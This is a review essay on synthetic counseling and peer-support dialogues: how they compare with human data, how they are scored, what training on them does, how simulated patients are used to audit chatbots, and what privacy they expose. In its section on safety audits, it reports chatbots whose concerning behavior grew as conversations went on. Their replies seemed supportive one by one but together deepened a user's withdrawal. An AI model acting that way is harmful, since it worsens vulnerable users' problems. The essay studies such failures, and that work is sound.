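The textbook sessions clearly beat ChatGPT's, but they beat human peer-support chats by nearly as much, so the result can't be explained simply by a model having written SMILE. Textbook authors choose and edit cases to demonstrate good counseling, which gives those cases an advantage over both ordinary support and synthetic dialogue. On comfort, ChatGPT's sessions did better against the textbook sessions than the peer-support chats did, although the raters compared the two with different textbook sessions.

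In one SMILE dialogue, a client mentions low mood and poor concentration, and the counselor immediately suggests anxiety or depression. In written comments, a professional counselor called this hasty. The same rater objected to the line that truly brave people seek help, because it implies that a client who is afraid to do so lacks courage. Both responses are supportive in tone, and their faults depend on what the client has said so far.

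The raters were less reliable at recognizing human writing. One professional and one student described an ESConv chat as robotic, though people had written both sides. The raters also disagreed about what good counseling is. One student preferred the same chat because it offered concrete solutions, while a professional criticized it for focusing on solving the problem. Expert raters can identify clinical faults, but a rater's complaint that a dialogue sounds artificial is weak evidence about who wrote it.

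### Expert and automatic scoring

Clinicians in these studies often faulted sentences that would have been acceptable at another point in treatment. For example, praise for an insight should come after the exposure, and a suggestion of depression should come after more questions. Scores for readability, vocabulary or general warmth can't detect these faults because they don't measure timing. LLM judges can also give scores that are too high, as they did for SQPsych's simulated therapists.

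An LLM judge may do better when it has an explicit standard for each skill. In *Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Psychotherapy Fidelity Assessment in Motivational Interviewing* (Kamaleddin, Mirjalili and colleagues, 2026), a model played a novice, intermediate or expert therapist in short synthetic sessions. A different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, scored the therapist on nine skills for motivational interviewing and 11 for CBT. The average CBT score, out of 6, rose from 0.83 for novices to 2.18 for intermediate therapists and 4.38 for experts.

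Sixteen people then scored ten sessions of each therapy. Gemini's scores agreed closely with the raters' average scores, with an intraclass correlation of 0.96 for motivational interviewing and 0.93 for CBT. Agreement was much stronger than in the SQPsych evaluation, but the task was easier because the researchers had instructed the novice to be directive and give premature advice, and the expert to do what earns high scores on the form. A single badly timed compliment in an otherwise competent session would be harder to catch. Only three of the 16 raters were clinicians, and none had the formal training that fidelity raters normally receive.

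Kamaleddin and colleagues also tested Gemini on AnnoMI's filmed demonstrations, where it distinguished good counseling from bad with 91.7% accuracy. But 110 of the 133 demonstrations are labeled "high quality," so rating every one as good would have been 82.7% accurate. Gemini may also have been trained on this public dataset.

These studies all relied on small samples of human judgment.

| Study | Raters | Material |
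|---|---|---|
| *Thousand Voices of Trauma* | 7 therapists | 2 sessions |
| *How Real Are Synthetic Therapy Conversations?* | 1 psychotherapist, reviewing the researchers' annotations | 5 published examples |
| *Psy-Insight* | 5 experts and 10 students | 20 pairs of cases |
| *PSI-Bench* | 20 professionals | Conversations from 12 patient profiles |
| Kamaleddin and colleagues | 3 physicians and 13 other people | 20 sessions |

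MAGneT's evaluation, in which psychologists compared 50 pairs of sessions, was larger than most of these. Adding raters makes each judgment more reliable, but finding uncommon faults requires more sessions. If a therapist makes a serious mistake in one session out of ten, there is an 81% chance that a sample of two sessions won't include it. Clinicians would need to read 29 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once.

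BN and colleagues say that annotating one session can take one person up to a week, so 29 sessions could take more than six months. An LLM judge with the treatment's checklist could screen every session with less human work. Clinicians would then read the sessions it flagged, along with a random sample of those it passed, to find mistakes it had missed. If the sample also included real sessions, and the clinicians did not know which were real, their ratings would show whether synthetic therapists make these mistakes more often than real ones.

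## How real peer support differs from generated support

A checklist written for therapists is a poor standard for peer support, because peers deliberately do some things that therapists avoid, such as telling their own stories, making small talk and speaking as equals. Generated support and professional counseling by people both contain little of this, so the difference between generated and peer support may come more from the supporter's role than from the use of a model.

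### What peers do that clinicians avoid

Suppose the invented woman who told her sister she had flu gets in touch with a peer support service. A counselor might answer, "It sounds as if going would have been too much. What was on your mind that day?" A peer might write, "Oh, I know that one. I told my brother I had food poisoning on the day of his wedding, then sat in my car for an hour. Did your sister believe you?"

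The peer's story shows her that someone else has told the same lie for much the same reason. It could also turn the conversation toward the wedding, which is one reason professional norms discourage counselors from talking about themselves. Peer support, however, uses personal stories as part of its method. *Artificial Allies* (Godeme, Hill and colleagues, 2024) lists appropriate self-disclosure among the marks of good peer support, along with listening, empathy and validation, and counts inappropriate self-disclosure as a fault.

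*AROMA* compares counselors with peers in conversations between people. Its developers used a language model to label what the supporter was mainly doing in each turn. Counselors spent 49.1% of their turns exploring the problem with questions, 21.5% reflecting the client's words and 13.9% affirming the client. Peers spent 41.8% affirming, 27.7% exploring and 16.5% giving direct advice or information. Judging by the published odds ratio, only about 4% of peers' turns were reflections.

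These figures can't show how often peers told their own stories, because the developers grouped most personal experience with reassurance. They combined skills like these partly because some, including self-disclosure, were missing from AI-written dialogues.

### Where examples of peer support come from

Most comparisons use ESConv's 1,300 chats between help-seekers and trained crowd-workers. The workers learned to explore the problem, offer comfort and then suggest action. Self-disclosure was one of the strategies they were taught, so they talked about themselves partly because of their training. They did not need to have been through similar trouble, and a reader can't tell whether their stories are true. ESConv is therefore only a stand-in for support based on lived experience.

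People on support platforms seek and give help for their own reasons. On TalkLife, a large online service, people post about their troubles and other users reply, usually without training. For *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations in Text-based Peer-to-Peer Mental Health Support*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2022) recruited 300 TalkLife supporters and had each answer ten existing posts outside the platform. Replies written without AI help averaged 1.48 out of 6 on an automatic measure of empathy, even though the supporters had just received some basic training.

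Reddit offers more material but less control over its quality. Alghamdi, Kumarage and colleagues (2025), in *REDDITESS*, collected 59,666 comments on 1,689 posts about depression, anxiety, stress, post-traumatic stress disorder and general mental health. In 8,503 cases, the original poster had replied to the comment. Software labeled these comments as effective support if they passed at least two of three tests:

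- The poster had thanked people for their support, either by editing the post or by commenting on it.
- At least one other user had upvoted the comment, and it was not controversial.
- The poster's reply to that comment contained thanks and was strongly positive.

About 67% of the comments passed. The first test gives every comment under a post the same result, so an upvoted comment under a thankful post counts as effective even if the poster replied to it angrily. When three annotators checked 564 comments, they agreed with 94.7% of the "effective" labels but only 27.3% of the "not effective" ones, because most of the comments the software rejected seemed supportive to them.

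### How often supporters talk about themselves

Gong and colleagues sorted supporters' messages into ESConv's eight strategies: questions, affirmation, reflection of feelings, restatement, suggestions, information, self-disclosure and "others," which includes greetings and small talk. The table shows how common self-disclosure was in each dataset and what share of messages used that dataset's two most common strategies. The last column, calculated from the published figures, gives that share without self-disclosure and "others."

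| Dataset | Self-disclosure | Top two of all eight strategies | Top two of the remaining six |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv (real peer support) | 11.9% | 43.8% | 64.3% |
| AnnoMI (role-played counseling) | 1.2% | 61.5% | 65.2% |
| PsyDial (real counselors, edited) | 1.2% | 52.5% | 59.5% |
| CACTUS | 0.0% | 58.7% | 60.8% |
| PsychEval | 0.1% | 94.0% | 95.7% |
| SimPsyDial | 0.1% | 66.6% | 71.0% |
| PsyChain | 0.1% | 71.2% | 71.6% |
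| New, one model, uncontrolled | 2.5% | 61.6% | 66.3% |
| New, one model, controlled | 1.8% | 68.0% | 73.8% |
| New, two models, uncontrolled | 0.0% | 77.8% | 81.4% |
| New, two models, controlled | 0.0% | 85.7% | 90.0% |

Two strategies account for more than half of the supporter's messages in every synthetic dataset. In CACTUS, PsychEval and SimPsyDial, they are suggestions and questions. In PsyChain and the new conversations, they are suggestions and affirmation. Gong and colleagues conclude that synthetic counselors have a narrower range than real supporters. (Elsewhere they give ESConv's top-two share as 34.6%, which doesn't match their own figures for each strategy.)

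In ESConv, the help-seeker's next message showed less distress after 45.5% of self-disclosures, compared with 45.1% of affirmations, 48.2% of suggestions and 30.4% of questions. Supporters may tell their own stories when the other person is already feeling better, so the figures do not prove that the stories helped. Still, they are some reason to doubt that self-disclosure is just a bad habit that training should remove.

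### Role or machine authorship

ESConv's supporters acted as peers, while the synthetic supporters were instructed to act as counselors. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that this explains part of the difference in self-disclosure and small talk. Arranging their figures by role and author shows how large that part may be.

| Supporter's role | Written by people | Written by a model |
|---|---|---|
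| Peer | 11.9% self-disclosure | Not reported |
| Counselor | 1.2% | 0.0–2.5% |

Human counselors disclosed about as little as synthetic ones, so the difference between the roles of peer and counselor could explain nearly all of the gap in self-disclosure. The comparison is imperfect because AnnoMI consists of demonstrations and a model edited the counselors' messages in PsyDial.

In the new two-model conversations, the counselor was instructed not to talk about itself or offer personal stories, and self-disclosure was 0.0%. The one-model prompt had no such rule, and the counselors it generated disclosed slightly more often than the human counselors.

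Role also explains some of the apparent narrowness. Self-disclosure and "others" make up almost a third of ESConv's supporter messages. Without them, ESConv's top-two share rises to 64.3%, higher than CACTUS's and close to that of the uncontrolled one-model conversations. PsychEval and the two-model conversations remain much narrower than any of the human datasets, so their lack of variety needs another explanation.

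Gong and colleagues tried to correct it by asking for a balanced mixture of six strategies. They measured balance with an evenness score, J, where p is the share of messages using each strategy:

J = −Σ p ln p ÷ ln 8

Scores range from 0 for a counselor who uses a single strategy to 1 for one who uses all eight equally. ESConv scores 0.89. The added instruction named only six strategies, omitting self-disclosure and small talk, so even a model that followed it perfectly and divided its messages equally among the six would score ln 6 ÷ ln 8, or 0.86, which is lower than ESConv's score.

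No model came close to that limit. GPT-4o rose from 0.62 to 0.64, Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.70 to 0.73, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.65 to 0.71, while GPT-6.1 Sol fell from 0.73 to 0.72. The prompt still told the counselor to validate the client's feelings, which may have worked against the new instruction. The supporter's role can't explain why the models so rarely used ordinary counseling strategies that the prompt requested.

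### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison would fill the empty cell in the table with a model acting as a peer. Researchers would give the model a personal history and let it talk about itself and chat. Human peers would receive the same instructions and talk with similar help-seekers for about as long. Adding groups of human and simulated counselors would let researchers measure the effects of role and authorship separately. The help-seekers would rate the whole conversation without knowing whether a person or a model wrote the replies.

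Parts of this already exist. Godeme and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write conversations with simulated peer supporters who had their own mental health histories. In one, a compassionate 35-year-old woman with post-traumatic stress disorder supported a distrustful 29-year-old man. But they tested isolated sentences and did not analyze how the simulated peers gave support. AROMA includes SocialSim, a set of synthetic peer-style chats modeled on ESConv, but its categories don't separate self-disclosure from reassurance.

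A model can write "I went through this too" as convincingly as a person, but it has not had the experience it describes. This difference would remain even in a perfectly matched comparison of real and generated support.

### AI and human supporters in similar settings

AROMA provides the closest available comparison. It estimates how AI supporters differ from human ones across 22,785 exchanges from 12 datasets, adjusting for the setting (peer support, counseling or motivational interviewing), the length of the turn and its position in the conversation.

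AI supporters favored exploring. Their odds of reflecting the person's words back rather than exploring were 0.09 times those of human supporters. Human counselors reflected about 44 times for every 100 times they explored, so an AI supporter with this odds ratio would reflect about four times. AI supporters also had lower odds of affirming (0.33 times) or directing (0.55 times) rather than exploring.

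These results seem to contradict those of Gong and colleagues, who found more suggestions in all eight synthetic datasets than in ESConv, and more affirmation in six of them. The two studies used different datasets and labels. AROMA gives each turn one label for its main function, but AI supporters often combine several functions in a turn. If a supporter sympathizes, praises the person and then asks a question in the same reply, AROMA may count only the question.

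Prompts also affect the odds ratios. SimPsyDial's counselor, for example, had instructions to avoid empathy, restatement and affirmation early in the session. AROMA adjusts for the setting but not for the prompts, and it doesn't report a separate result for AI in peer support.

AI supporters change roles less often, a finding that depends less on any one category. Supporters switched roles between consecutive exchanges 62% of the time when both speakers were people, 52% when both were models, and 36% in human–AI conversations. The human–AI group may include PsyDial, in which the supporter is human and the client is generated, so the 36% may not describe AI supporters alone.

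Instructions at each turn can make a model more flexible. AROMA chose a role for each reply based on how often human supporters move from one role to another, then told DeepSeek-V3 to write the reply in that role. Compared with a simple prompt, this reduced the difference between the model's mix of roles and that of human supporters by 70% to 85%, though DeepSeek-V3 also labeled the roles, so it was partly checking its own work. In the peer setting, the steered replies still averaged about 21 words, compared with 15 for human replies.

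### When generated replies pass or win

Generated support looks better in single sentences and replies. Godeme and colleagues showed 100 sentences, 31 from real peer support conversations and 69 from GPT-4 Turbo, to 13 professional peer supporters and nine university staff who were familiar with AI. The raters labeled each sentence "definitely human," "maybe human," "I don't know," "maybe AI" or "definitely AI."

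The researchers report an accuracy of 43.1% and describe this as worse than chance, but a score of 50% doesn't represent chance here because they gave a correct "maybe" only 60% of the credit for a correct "definitely." Someone who always answered "maybe" would average 30% by guessing and would score 60% by being right every time.

A better measure is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a rater rates a random human sentence as more human than a random synthetic one, counting ties as half. Chance is 0.5. Peer supporters averaged 0.59 and the AI-familiar group 0.61, so both groups could detect some difference, but not reliably. Yet when peer supporters judged a sentence to be human, a model had written it 83.3% of the time, which is worse than chance because only 69% of all the sentences were synthetic. The paper does not reconcile the two results.

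Peer supporters were also more likely to attribute a sentence to AI if it showed poor support. They seem to have treated good practice as a sign of human writing, which would favor a model that writes consistently kind sentences.

Readers may also prefer generated replies. *The Role of AI in Peer Support for Young People* (Young, Jawara and colleagues, 2024) asked 622 Americans aged 18 to 24 to rate four replies to each of four messages from young people seeking help. Participants did not know the sources of the replies. The peer replies were real replies from young people. A clinical psychologist wrote the therapist replies, a researcher used crisis-line training materials to write the "adult mentor" replies, and GPT-3.5 wrote the AI replies.

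| Source of reply | Average liking, all topics (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Adult mentor | 3.51 |
| AI | 3.46 |
| Therapist | 3.29 |
| Peer | 3.03 |

Participants preferred the AI replies to messages about relationships, self-expression and physical health. For the message about suicidal thoughts, they liked the mentor's reply most (3.59) and the AI's least (2.82). The peer's reply came second, though participants found it superficial and some compared it to AI writing.

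Each source had only one reply per topic, so one poor reply could decide a result. GPT-3.5 is also too old to show how people would rate a current model's replies about suicidal thoughts. The participants imagined a friend's message rather than seeking help themselves, and their ratings do not show how the original senders would have felt.

Sharma and colleagues tested AI software that suggested edits to supporters' replies, such as replacing "Don't worry!" with "It must be a real struggle!" Other TalkLife users found the AI-assisted replies more empathetic in 46.9% of comparisons and the unassisted ones in 37.4%. On the automatic measure, average empathy rose from 1.48 to 1.77. It rose more among supporters who said they found replies difficult to write, from 1.25 to 1.74. The researchers excluded posts about suicide and self-harm, the subject on which AI did worst in the study by Young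 and colleagues.

### Why sentences can pass when conversations differ

In ESConv, 88% of supporter messages contain no self-disclosure, so a single message without it is weak evidence that the supporter never talks about themselves. An ESConv chat has about 15 supporter messages. If each had an independent 11.9% chance of containing self-disclosure, only about 15% of chats would have none (0.881^15). The true share is probably higher because some supporters disclose much more than others. Still, a reader who saw several complete chats would have a good chance of noticing that one group of supporters never mentioned their own lives.

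Repetition can't be detected from a single sentence either. "That sounds exhausting. Could you try telling your sister a little of this?" is a plausible reply to the invented woman. But if the supporter sympathizes and suggests something in every reply, the pattern becomes obvious, even though each sentence could still seem plausible on its own. A reader also can't tell from a single sentence whether one speaker's message affects the other's, which is where synthetic dialogues differed most consistently from ESConv.

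Godeme and colleagues acknowledge that raters might do better with more context. Their test suits the software they hoped to build, which labels individual sentences. The test does not show that the generated conversations resemble peer support.

### Peer supporters judged by professionals

*Artificial Allies* treats good practice as already defined by experts, but *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* found that peers and professionals can disagree about it. Twelve trained peer supporters in Singapore each chatted with a simulated client for about half an hour. After each client message, GPT-4o offered three possible replies: an open question, an expression of empathy, and reassurance or information. Nine supporters used the suggestions, most often after editing them. Six professionals (four counselors, a clinical psychologist and a medical social worker) then each reviewed two recordings.

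The professionals praised much of the supporters' listening and encouragement but often found their advice premature. Several supporters, however, said they tried to stay alongside the client instead of giving advice. Reviewers also thought that supporters sometimes moved to solutions without exploring the client's distress. They were especially concerned when this happened after a possible sign of risk, such as the client's wish to "escape from all these."

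A counselor reviewing the chats praised one supporter's self-disclosure, a mention of personal ways of coping that didn't take attention away from the client. The same counselor criticized another supporter for writing "I am just like you too," because the remark didn't fit the client's low energy and the supporter missed a chance to explore it. Another reviewer said that more than ten minutes of small talk had turned a chat into a "pen-pal conversation."

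A counselor wondered whether an AI had written one supporter's long, scripted messages. A person had written them, and the counselor noted that this supporter had ignored more suitable suggestions from the software.

The researchers warn against treating every disagreement as a supporter's mistake. Personal stories and practical check-ins can create solidarity between peers. The researchers also argue that many professional standards come from Western therapy, while people in Singapore may value emotional restraint and express distress indirectly. Giving advice early could therefore be an ordinary way of showing care there.

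The study can't show which view is right, because the client was simulated and only one professional reviewed each chat. A real help-seeker might have welcomed the personal story that the counselor disliked, or might have stopped replying.

### Faults of real peer support data

Real peer support isn't always good. Participants in Young and colleagues' study called the real peer reply about relationships harsh, rude and lacking in empathy. A model trained to copy such replies would become more realistic but less helpful. The peers had no particular training, so their replies may reflect how young people text their friends more than how organized peer support works.

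Datasets also leave out many of the conversations that went badly. Alghamdi and colleagues kept only edited posts whose posters had replied to comments, and excluded any exchange with a deleted post or comment. Someone who deleted a post after a cruel reply would not appear in the data. ESConv's developers favored conversations after which help-seekers rated their emotion as less intense. Both kinds of filtering make peer support look more successful than it is.

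The software's definition of success adds another bias. Alghamdi and colleagues write that posters answered effective comments at greater length, but their table shows shorter answers in all five communities. This may be because two of their three tests check for thanks, which people can give in a few words. A comment that prompts a long, painful reply may have helped more than one that gets a quick "thanks," but is less likely to pass.

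Consent is a problem even when posts are public. Someone who describes a trauma on Reddit is writing to other members and may not expect the post to become training data. A search for a distinctive sentence from the post could also lead back to the poster's account. Commenters have privacy interests too, because they reveal their own illnesses and family troubles when they offer support.

Most of this evidence is in English. AROMA's counseling data include Chinese and Japanese, but all its peer support datasets are English. Its developers chose datasets to fit their study and did not survey every language, so others may exist. PsyQA contains Chinese forum answers, but these are single long answers rather than conversations. Translating ESConv to fill the gap would also carry over its supporters' habits, including when they give advice and how much they say about themselves.

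## Training and testing systems on synthetic conversations

Fine-tuning on SQPsych and MAGneT dialogues improved small models on some counseling tasks, but those studies mostly compared one synthetic dataset with another. To measure how much synthetic data helps or hurts, researchers have to train the same model separately on synthetic, real and mixed data, then test every version on the same task.

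### Adding synthetic examples to real ones

Cabrera Lozoya, Hernández Lúa and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Empathy*, trained a small language model to detect empathy in a helper's reply. The model rated three kinds of empathy as absent, weak or strong. In an emotional reaction, the helper expresses warmth or concern. In an interpretation, the helper shows an understanding of what the person feels. In an exploration, the helper asks about feelings the person has not mentioned.

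The researchers labeled 579 real exchanges between clients and professionals, 365 from an Australian webchat service for young people and 214 from a published collection of therapy transcripts. They also had GPT-3 and Falcon 7B, an open model, write 10,464 synthetic exchanges. They kept the real therapy exchanges for testing and started training from 3,081 exchanges on Reddit's mental health forums. In one experiment, they added up to 420 synthetic exchanges to the Reddit data, and in another they replaced up to half of the Reddit exchanges with synthetic ones.

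The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Kind of empathy | Reddit only | Reddit plus 420 synthetic | Half of Reddit replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 0.48 | 0.53 | About the same |
| Interpretation | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Emotional reaction | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Interpretation scores improved the most in both experiments. One likely reason is that only 6% of the Reddit exchanges contained a weak interpretation, compared with a third of the therapy exchanges. The 420 added exchanges had equal numbers of absent, weak and strong interpretations, which nearly doubled the number of weak examples. But the score also rose by 0.11 when the researchers replaced Reddit exchanges with synthetic ones in the original proportions, so the added weak examples can't be the whole explanation. The synthetic exchanges imitated therapy, so they may have resembled the test material more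 than Reddit comments did.

The paper gives a score of 0.60 for interpretation with 390 added exchanges but 0.48 with 420, so either the results are very noisy or one number is wrong. Its conclusion also describes replacing the original data "entirely," although the researchers never replaced more than half.

Cabrera Lozoya and colleagues suggest that synthetic data can replace records containing protected health information. Their experiment doesn't test this, because the data they replaced came from Reddit and no version of the model was trained on real therapy sessions. The task also didn't require realistic conversations, since software can learn to recognize empathy from single replies.

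### Synthetic, interview and mixed data

Xu, Orzechowski and colleagues (2025), in *MentalChat16K*, trained models to write replies. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 9,775 of the question-and-answer pairs in their dataset, covering 33 topics such as anxiety and family conflict. The other 6,338 pairs come from 378 sessions in which health coaches supported people caring for someone in palliative or hospice care.

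The second part is only partly real, because a small model, Mistral 7B, condensed each page of transcript into one question and one answer. A language model therefore wrote the final text of both parts.

The researchers fine-tuned seven models on the interviews, on the synthetic data and on both. All versions then answered 200 questions from Reddit and a mental health forum, and two LLM judges scored the answers on seven qualities. With seven models and seven qualities, each judge made 49 comparisons. GPT-4 Turbo scored the synthetic-only version highest in 48 of them, while Gemini Pro scored the interview-only version highest, sometimes in a tie, in 42.

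When Xu and colleagues averaged the two judges' scores, training on synthetic data alone gave the highest score for six of the seven models. But GPT-4's scores differed more between versions than Gemini's did, so GPT-4 largely determined which version ranked highest. For Mistral 7B v0.1, the synthetic version averaged 7.92 and the interview version 7.78, because GPT-4 scored the synthetic version 0.48 points higher while Gemini scored it only 0.21 points lower.

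Four people also ranked answers to 50 of the questions. Each ranking included seven answers, with 1 the best. The table shows average ranks.

| Model | Not fine-tuned | Interviews | Synthetic | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4.45 | 3.79 | 3.65 | 3.55 |
| Mistral Instruct | 3.20 | 2.55 | 2.35 | 3.10 |
| Mistral v0.1 | 5.15 | 3.30 | 1.90 | 2.60 |
| Mixtral Instruct | 6.25 | 3.10 | 1.55 | 2.70 |
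| Mixtral v0.1 | 5.60 | 2.55 | 1.90 | 3.05 |
| Vicuna | 3.75 | 3.85 | 4.00 | 3.37 |
| Zephyr | 4.20 | 2.90 | 2.05 | 2.85 |

For five of the seven models, the human raters preferred training on synthetic data alone, and adding the interviews made the answers worse. Training Vicuna on either the synthetic data or the interviews alone produced answers that ranked below the original model's. The researchers describe the human rankings as consistent with both LLM judges, but Gemini mostly preferred the versions trained on interviews.

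Mixing the real interviews with the synthetic conversations may have hurt performance because the two cover different subjects. The interviews concern people caring for a dying patient, while the test questions, much like the synthetic conversations, cover a wide range of problems. The experiment therefore can't show that synthetic data is better than real data on the same subjects.

Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 favors wording like its own, since OpenAI also made GPT-3.5, the model that wrote the synthetic data. That doesn't explain why the human raters had the same preference, but length might. According to a table in the paper, the synthetic answers average 364 words and the interview answers 236, though the table swaps the sizes of the two sets and may have swapped the lengths too. LLM judges often rate longer text higher, and the instructions for this test called for "comprehensive"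 answers, which one of the seven criteria also rewarded. A long, well-organized answer could therefore score well with both GPT-4 and human raters. The four raters had backgrounds in computer science and medical sciences, and a counselor might have preferred a short question to several paragraphs of advice.

### Simulated patients as testers

In a chatbot test, the model playing the patient, called the auditor, can react to each reply, so it can expose failures that a fixed list of questions would miss.

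In one example from *EMPATH*, a safety benchmark by Chacón Sartori (2026) of the company MindSurf, the auditor plays a 35-year-old Mexican woman who insists that she is fine and only a little tired. The benchmark is unrelated to the study of crisis conversations with the same name. In passing, she mentions that she has not eaten for three days, has given away her cat because she can't look after it, and has canceled therapy because there is no point. If the chatbot asks whether she is in crisis, she denies it. An LLM judge then checks whether the chatbot responded to what she disclosed or accepted her denial.

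Other failures develop slowly. *The Slow Drift of Support*, a 2026 test of whether chatbots keep professional boundaries, used GPT-5.2 to generate patients who kept asking for the same reassurance in different words. Weilnhammer and colleagues looked for conversations in which replies that each seem supportive gradually make the problem worse. If the invented woman who skipped her sister's birthday dinner asked a chatbot about each later invitation, it could kindly reassure her every time that staying home was fine, and together those replies would help her withdraw from her family.

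In an audit of nine chatbots, concerning behavior increased as conversations went on. Among simulated users with a mental health problem, it was most common with those who had psychosis or mania and least common with those who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. It was less common with simulated users who had no mental health problem, so the results didn't just reflect how the chatbots treat everyone. Newer versions generally did better than older ones, except for Grok. All nine chatbots are now outdated, so the ranking is of little use for judging current products.

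### When related models play several parts

An audit can become circular if the same model, or models from one developer, generate the patient's messages, the replies and the scores. All three may then reflect the same assumptions about how a patient behaves and what a good answer looks like.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning large language models for cognitive behavioral therapy*, used the same version of GPT-4 to write patient profiles, play the therapist and label the replies that human therapists had given in real sessions. Each profile contained the patient's automatic thoughts, the quick and often unexamined thoughts that therapists try to bring out in CBT. After a conversation of four exchanges, another model guessed these thoughts from the transcript. The researchers took a correct guess as evidence that the therapist had drawn them out.

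Suppose a patient profile describes a man with post-traumatic stress disorder who thinks, "It was my fault." A model could predict this thought from the diagnosis alone, because models would typically generate it for such a patient. Asking for the same prediction before the therapist has spoken would show how much the therapist contributed.

The comparison with human therapists was less circular, because the clients' words came from transcripts of human counseling sessions. The therapist model gave the same type of reply as the human therapist 43% of the time, compared with 16% for a model without CBT instructions. However, 37% of the human replies were questions about the client's experiences, so a program that always asked such a question would have matched the human at least 37% of the time.

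Weilnhammer and colleagues tried to test for circularity. In their main audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users and Claude models did the scoring. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the safest chatbot, averaging 1.02 on a scale where 1 means no concerning behavior and 10 means clearly harmful behavior. When they repeated its audit with GPT-5 playing the users and doing the scoring, its score rose to 1.90. The next-best chatbot, GPT-5, had scored 3.02, so they conclude that using related models did not cause Claude's lead.

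That conclusion is too strong, because GPT-5's 3.02 came from the original audit by Claude. The researchers repeated the audit for only one of the nine chatbots, so the others might also have scored differently with a new auditor and judge. GPT-5.2's scores for the original conversations are better evidence. They correlated with Claude Opus 4.5's at 0.91, which suggests that the choice of judge mattered little. But Claude had written the users' messages in those conversations, so this doesn't show whether a different auditor would have found the same failures.

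Clinicians' ratings provide a check from outside the models, but not a very firm one, because clinicians often disagree with each other on this question. The correlation between two clinicians' ratings was 0.41, and between a clinician's ratings and the LLM judge's it was 0.49, so the judge was about as consistent with a clinician as another clinician was.

Judges from different developers can still agree because both are too lenient. In *EMPATH*, an OpenAI model played the users, and judges from OpenAI and Anthropic gave scores within one point of each other 93% of the time. But when Chacón Sartori replaced the Anthropic judge's ten-point scale with five yes-or-no questions per quality, the results showed that the original scores had been too generous on 10 of the 19 qualities. Psychologists helped write the criteria, but no clinicians scored the conversations for comparison.

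Chance also makes chatbots hard to compare. The three chatbots in *EMPATH* had overall scores within 0.74 points of each other but differed by up to six points on single qualities. Each of those differences comes from one conversation per chatbot. When Chacón Sartori ran the same test five times, even the steadiest chatbot's score on one crisis measure ranged from 2 to 10, so a six-point lead could disappear on the next run. Averaging more runs would make comparisons fairer, but developers should also report the worst run, because a person in crisis has only one conversation.

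### What a pass in one language shows

HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, has 5,000 conversations, most of them synthetic. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests that includes HealthBench, describes the conversations as covering diverse languages and regions, though Chacón Sartori calls the benchmark English. A chatbot's overall score on a multilingual benchmark doesn't show how well it performs in any one language, especially if few of the conversations are in that language.

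Some requirements also vary by country. An American in crisis can call 988, but someone in Mexico needs a local service, so *EMPATH*'s criteria for Mexican users require one, such as Línea de la Vida. The criteria also list indirect expressions of distress, including *no tiene sentido seguir* ("there's no point in going on"). A chatbot that recognizes such expressions in English could still miss them in Spanish, though *EMPATH* doesn't measure how often this happens. The paper is also inconsistent about its own tests, which it describes as running in Mexican Spanish but elsewhere mentions combining results from both versions.

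Developers may assume that a system found safe in one language will be safe in others. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) used single, simulated messages in English to test a system for detecting crises. It acknowledges these limits but adds that language models often transfer well across languages.

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) provides evidence against relying on a test in one language to cover others, though it concerns general safety, not mental health. It reports that safety verdicts agreed across 12 South Asian languages only 12.8% of the time. If agreement required all 12 verdicts to match, this result is compatible with fairly high agreement between pairs. For example, if the verdict were "safe" for 84% of prompts in each language, independently of the other languages, any two languages would agree 73% of the time, but all 12 would agree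 only about 12% of the time. Even so, two languages that disagree on a quarter of prompts would be too inconsistent for one test to cover both.

In mental health, Xu and Hu found that the same models gave more stigmatizing answers in Chinese than in English, and some of the LLM judges used by Xu and Abdullah did much worse in Bengali. A pass in English therefore suggests that a chatbot has the relevant knowledge, but not that it will use it in Bengali. A pass in Bengali isn't much better evidence if no one has checked the LLM judge. Developers need scenarios written for the place where people will use the chatbot, and clinicians who speak the language to score a sample of the transcripts.

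### What synthesis protects

A fully synthetic dataset includes no real client sessions, but it may still contain private information because language models sometimes repeat sensitive passages from their training data. If a developer grounds a dialogue in a real questionnaire or case note, the simulated client may also reveal facts about the person in the record, even though every sentence is new.

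Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, show how much a conversation can reveal about the profile behind it. They wanted to know what a chatbot company could learn about its users, but their method can also test whether a synthetic conversation reflects the profile it was generated from.

The study used 240 profiles from a national health survey in the United States, with equal numbers of people in low, moderate and serious distress. Each profile covered 21 attributes, such as age, occupation and history of counseling. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the person, with instructions to treat personal information as private, and GPT-5.4 played a chatbot that had not seen the profile. GPT-5.4 then read each transcript and made up to three guesses about each attribute for which it found evidence.

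The model guessed about nine of the 21 attributes per conversation, or 43%. Its first guess for these was right 76.5% of the time, so a conversation exposed an average of 33% of the profile (0.43 × 0.765). The average was 41% when a match with any of its three guesses counted as correct. In the worst case, the model recovered 15 attributes, which described a married 43-year-old woman who treated patients at a hospital, lived with her child, had anxiety and depression, and had recently received counseling.

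People in serious distress exposed no more than people in low distress, and longer conversations revealed only slightly more than shorter ones.

The most alarming figures come from the more generous count, which treats an attribute as exposed if any of three guesses is right. By that count, Wang and colleagues report that 45% of conversations exposed all six of the most sensitive attributes. But as the researchers point out, one of the six, the level of distress, has only three possible values, so three guesses are bound to include the correct one. Two others, both about whether the person has received counseling, are yes-or-no questions. The researchers don't report how well a model would do by guessing the most common answer without reading the conversation. Some of these guesses would have been easy, since everyone in the study was seeking support.

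Someone could recover a person's attributes without being able to identify the person. The survey data were already public, so this study put nobody at new risk. With a clinic's records, a combination such as age, occupation, family and diagnosis could let a colleague or relative recognize the patient. Developers can reduce the risk by changing or combining profiles before generation, then running a test like this one to see what a reader could still recover. But these changes may also break the link between symptoms and circumstances that made the real record useful.

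### Comparing the simulated users with real clients

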